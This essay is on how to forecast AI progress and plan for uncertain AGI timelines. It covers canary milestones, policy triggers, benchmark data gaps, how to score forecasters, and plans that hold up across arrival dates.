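Forecasters can decide in advance what evidence would make them change a forecast. *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, proposes a way to choose that evidence. The method starts with an event people care about, such as the arrival of high-level machine intelligence. Experts list milestones that might lead to it, then draw an arrow from each milestone to any others it would help researchers reach. A milestone with many outgoing arrows serves as a warning, because reaching it would make progress likely in several areas at once. The paper calls these milestones canaries, after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

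Progress in continual learning might improve several AI abilities. An agent that kept learning could get better at a particular job, need fewer examples for the next one, and correct its own mistakes over a long project. A video model with more accurate physics might mainly help robots, so a forecaster with limited time has more reason to watch continual learning.

Cremer and Whittlestone's method of mapping milestones takes a lot of experts' time, and it gives warning only of routes those experts have thought of. GPT-6 Astra, for example, nearly solved the ARC-AGI-3 games by keeping good notes, without changing its weights, so anyone waiting for continual learning would have missed that advance. Forecasters also can't know in advance whether the mapped milestones will come before the breakthroughs they are meant to signal.

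Working backwards from a date gives a more specific test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticized Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 for being imprecise and lacking intermediate predictions. The post tried to define the prediction so that events could prove it true or false, and to describe what would have to happen in the years before 2027. This method doesn't require mapping every route to AGI. But it tests only one forecast, and progress can fall behind such a schedule and then catch up, as it may have done with *AI 2027*.

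In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments choose explicit triggers for reassessing their plans. For example, they say officials should revise assumptions that depend on AGI being far away if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. They warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if AI proves transformative in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking measures in real time, including time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them, and looking for sudden breaks as well as trends.

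A trigger makes inconvenient evidence harder to explain away only if people agree on when it has been met, and both examples are open to argument. AI took part in more than 90% of Anthropic's research tasks but completed none alone, so one official could see substantial automation where another sees none. AI may succeed at software projects lasting weeks only when they're easy to check, and officials could disagree about whether those projects count.

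Sarma and colleagues think different policies should depend on different evidence. In their view, safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do, support for workers can respond to actual changes in jobs and productivity, and research funding should continue regardless of when people expect advances to arrive. This seems sensible, since a government that retrained workers whenever benchmark scores jumped would waste a lot of money.

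### Whether the measurements are good enough

Allowing for surprises depends on having reliable indicators to watch. In August 2026 Costa published an audit of the public evidence on AI progress. He had intended to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, but after assembling records of 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, he found that he couldn't do so without strong extra assumptions.

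He wanted to relate a system's training computation to the length of task it could complete, but only seven of the 62 systems had figures for both. Companies that keep their models private mostly don't publish training computation, and it was missing for 19 of the 27 private systems, including every one from 2026. All 35 systems with freely downloadable weights had estimates of training computation, but none had a time horizon from METR. Because the two sets of records barely overlap, collecting more of the same data wouldn't help.

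Costa's comparison of METR's old and new tests covered only seven systems. He estimated that a comparison this small would reliably detect only changes of about 25% or more in METR's scale, and that detecting a 10% change would take about 31 systems tested on both versions. He recommends choosing a group of models in advance and retesting all of them whenever a test changes.

He acknowledges that the audit has limits. He chose the 62 systems himself, so his percentages don't describe all of AI, and he used only public evidence. Companies know how much computation they used and may have far better records. That is a good argument for RAND's proposal that companies track the automation of their own research in a standard format, although Sarma and colleagues expect individual companies to resist sharing the results.

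Triggers need less data than Costa's forecast did, because an official only has to know whether a system has passed a certain level. But a system's measured result can change when the tests do. If a government had set a trigger at a time horizon of three hours, GPT-5 would have met it when METR changed its tests in January 2026, five months after the model came out, even though the model had not changed.

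A measure may also stop working just when forecasters need it. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo worried that METR would have practically given up on measuring horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are much more expensive to build and to test on people. Forecasters might then be unable to tell steady growth from an explosion. METR extended its tests in November 2026, so it hadn't given up by then. Kokotajlo also noted a flaw in METR's calculation, which can give a model a shorter horizon when it improves on some tasks, though he doubted this mattered much in practice.

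Forecasters' track records are an unreliable guide to how well they allow for surprises. Sempere writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that predicting no change can work well until something changes. He imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or similar catastrophe, so one happens every 50 years on average. Until a catastrophe happens, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say roughly zero. If the 2% is a yearly chance, there is about an 82% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, leaving the more accurate forecasters with the worse record.

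Even the catastrophe may not do much to correct this if forecasters are judged by Brier scores, which use squared errors. After 49 quiet years and one disaster, someone who said 2% every year has a total penalty of 0.98, and someone who said zero has 1.00. The logarithmic rule is much harsher, giving an infinite penalty to anyone who called the event impossible. People who choose forecasters by their past scores should therefore check which rule produced the scores and whether the record contains any surprises. At AI Impacts' estimate of a 0.1% chance of a jump per trend per year, a ten-year record for a single trend will almost never contain one.

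Sempere also suspects that in AI the correct hypothesis often isn't among the ones people are considering. Hardly anyone anticipated the rise of language models, and MIRI didn't either, though it had thought about AI for years. Careful updating can't help a forecaster who gave the correct hypothesis no probability. She can set aside some probability for routes she hasn't thought of, but she has no good way to decide how much.

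### Acting without a date

Writing for RAND, Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for AGI without trying to predict exactly when it will arrive, just as planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or a major terrorist attack without first agreeing how likely it is. The best actions would then be those that are useful across many arrival dates. Paying for independent tests of AI systems is probably one of these, because officials will need to know what the systems can do whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2058.

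Other actions are worthwhile only if AGI comes early. Suppose a government could spend £100 million now on emergency defences that would prevent £1 billion of damage if AGI arrived within three years. If it puts the chance of AGI arriving by then at 10%, the expected benefit is £100 million, which only equals the cost. It could instead spend £10 million on plans and contracts, and buy the defences only if a trigger is met.

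If the trigger gave enough warning before half of early arrivals, the second plan's expected gain would be £35 million. With a 20% chance of a false alarm when AGI isn't coming, the gain would fall to £17 million. If the trigger gave enough warning before only one in ten early arrivals, the plan would lose money on average, even without false alarms. Waiting for evidence is therefore a good policy only if the measurements are good, so the problems Costa found also affect this plan.

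Preparing for every date can be expensive, because a crash programme for 2027 and a thirty-year research programme compete for the same budget and often the same experts. Such plans can also be vague. RAND says a good strategy needs flexibility, adaptiveness and robustness, but officials could claim all three for almost anything they already wanted to fund. Sempere similarly complains that many forecasting questions, such as those about the number of papers published, don't inform any particular decision.

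Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to say how their predicted dates would change under different policies, which would help. But such conditional forecasts are hard to score. Sempere points out that if a forecast of disaster persuades people to prevent it, nobody can find out what would have happened if they had done nothing. He also warns against replacing forecasts with scenarios altogether. Scenarios can assume even more about the future than forecasts do, and their writers may have no way to notice that none of the scenarios fits what is happening.

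Planners can make a plan less vague by spelling out what happens under it in each case. thezvi rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that assumes the crucial events come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company slows down for a few months to make its AI safe. Lifland told AXRP that the team also spent a while trying to write a version that would still end well if the company needed much longer, but they couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic.
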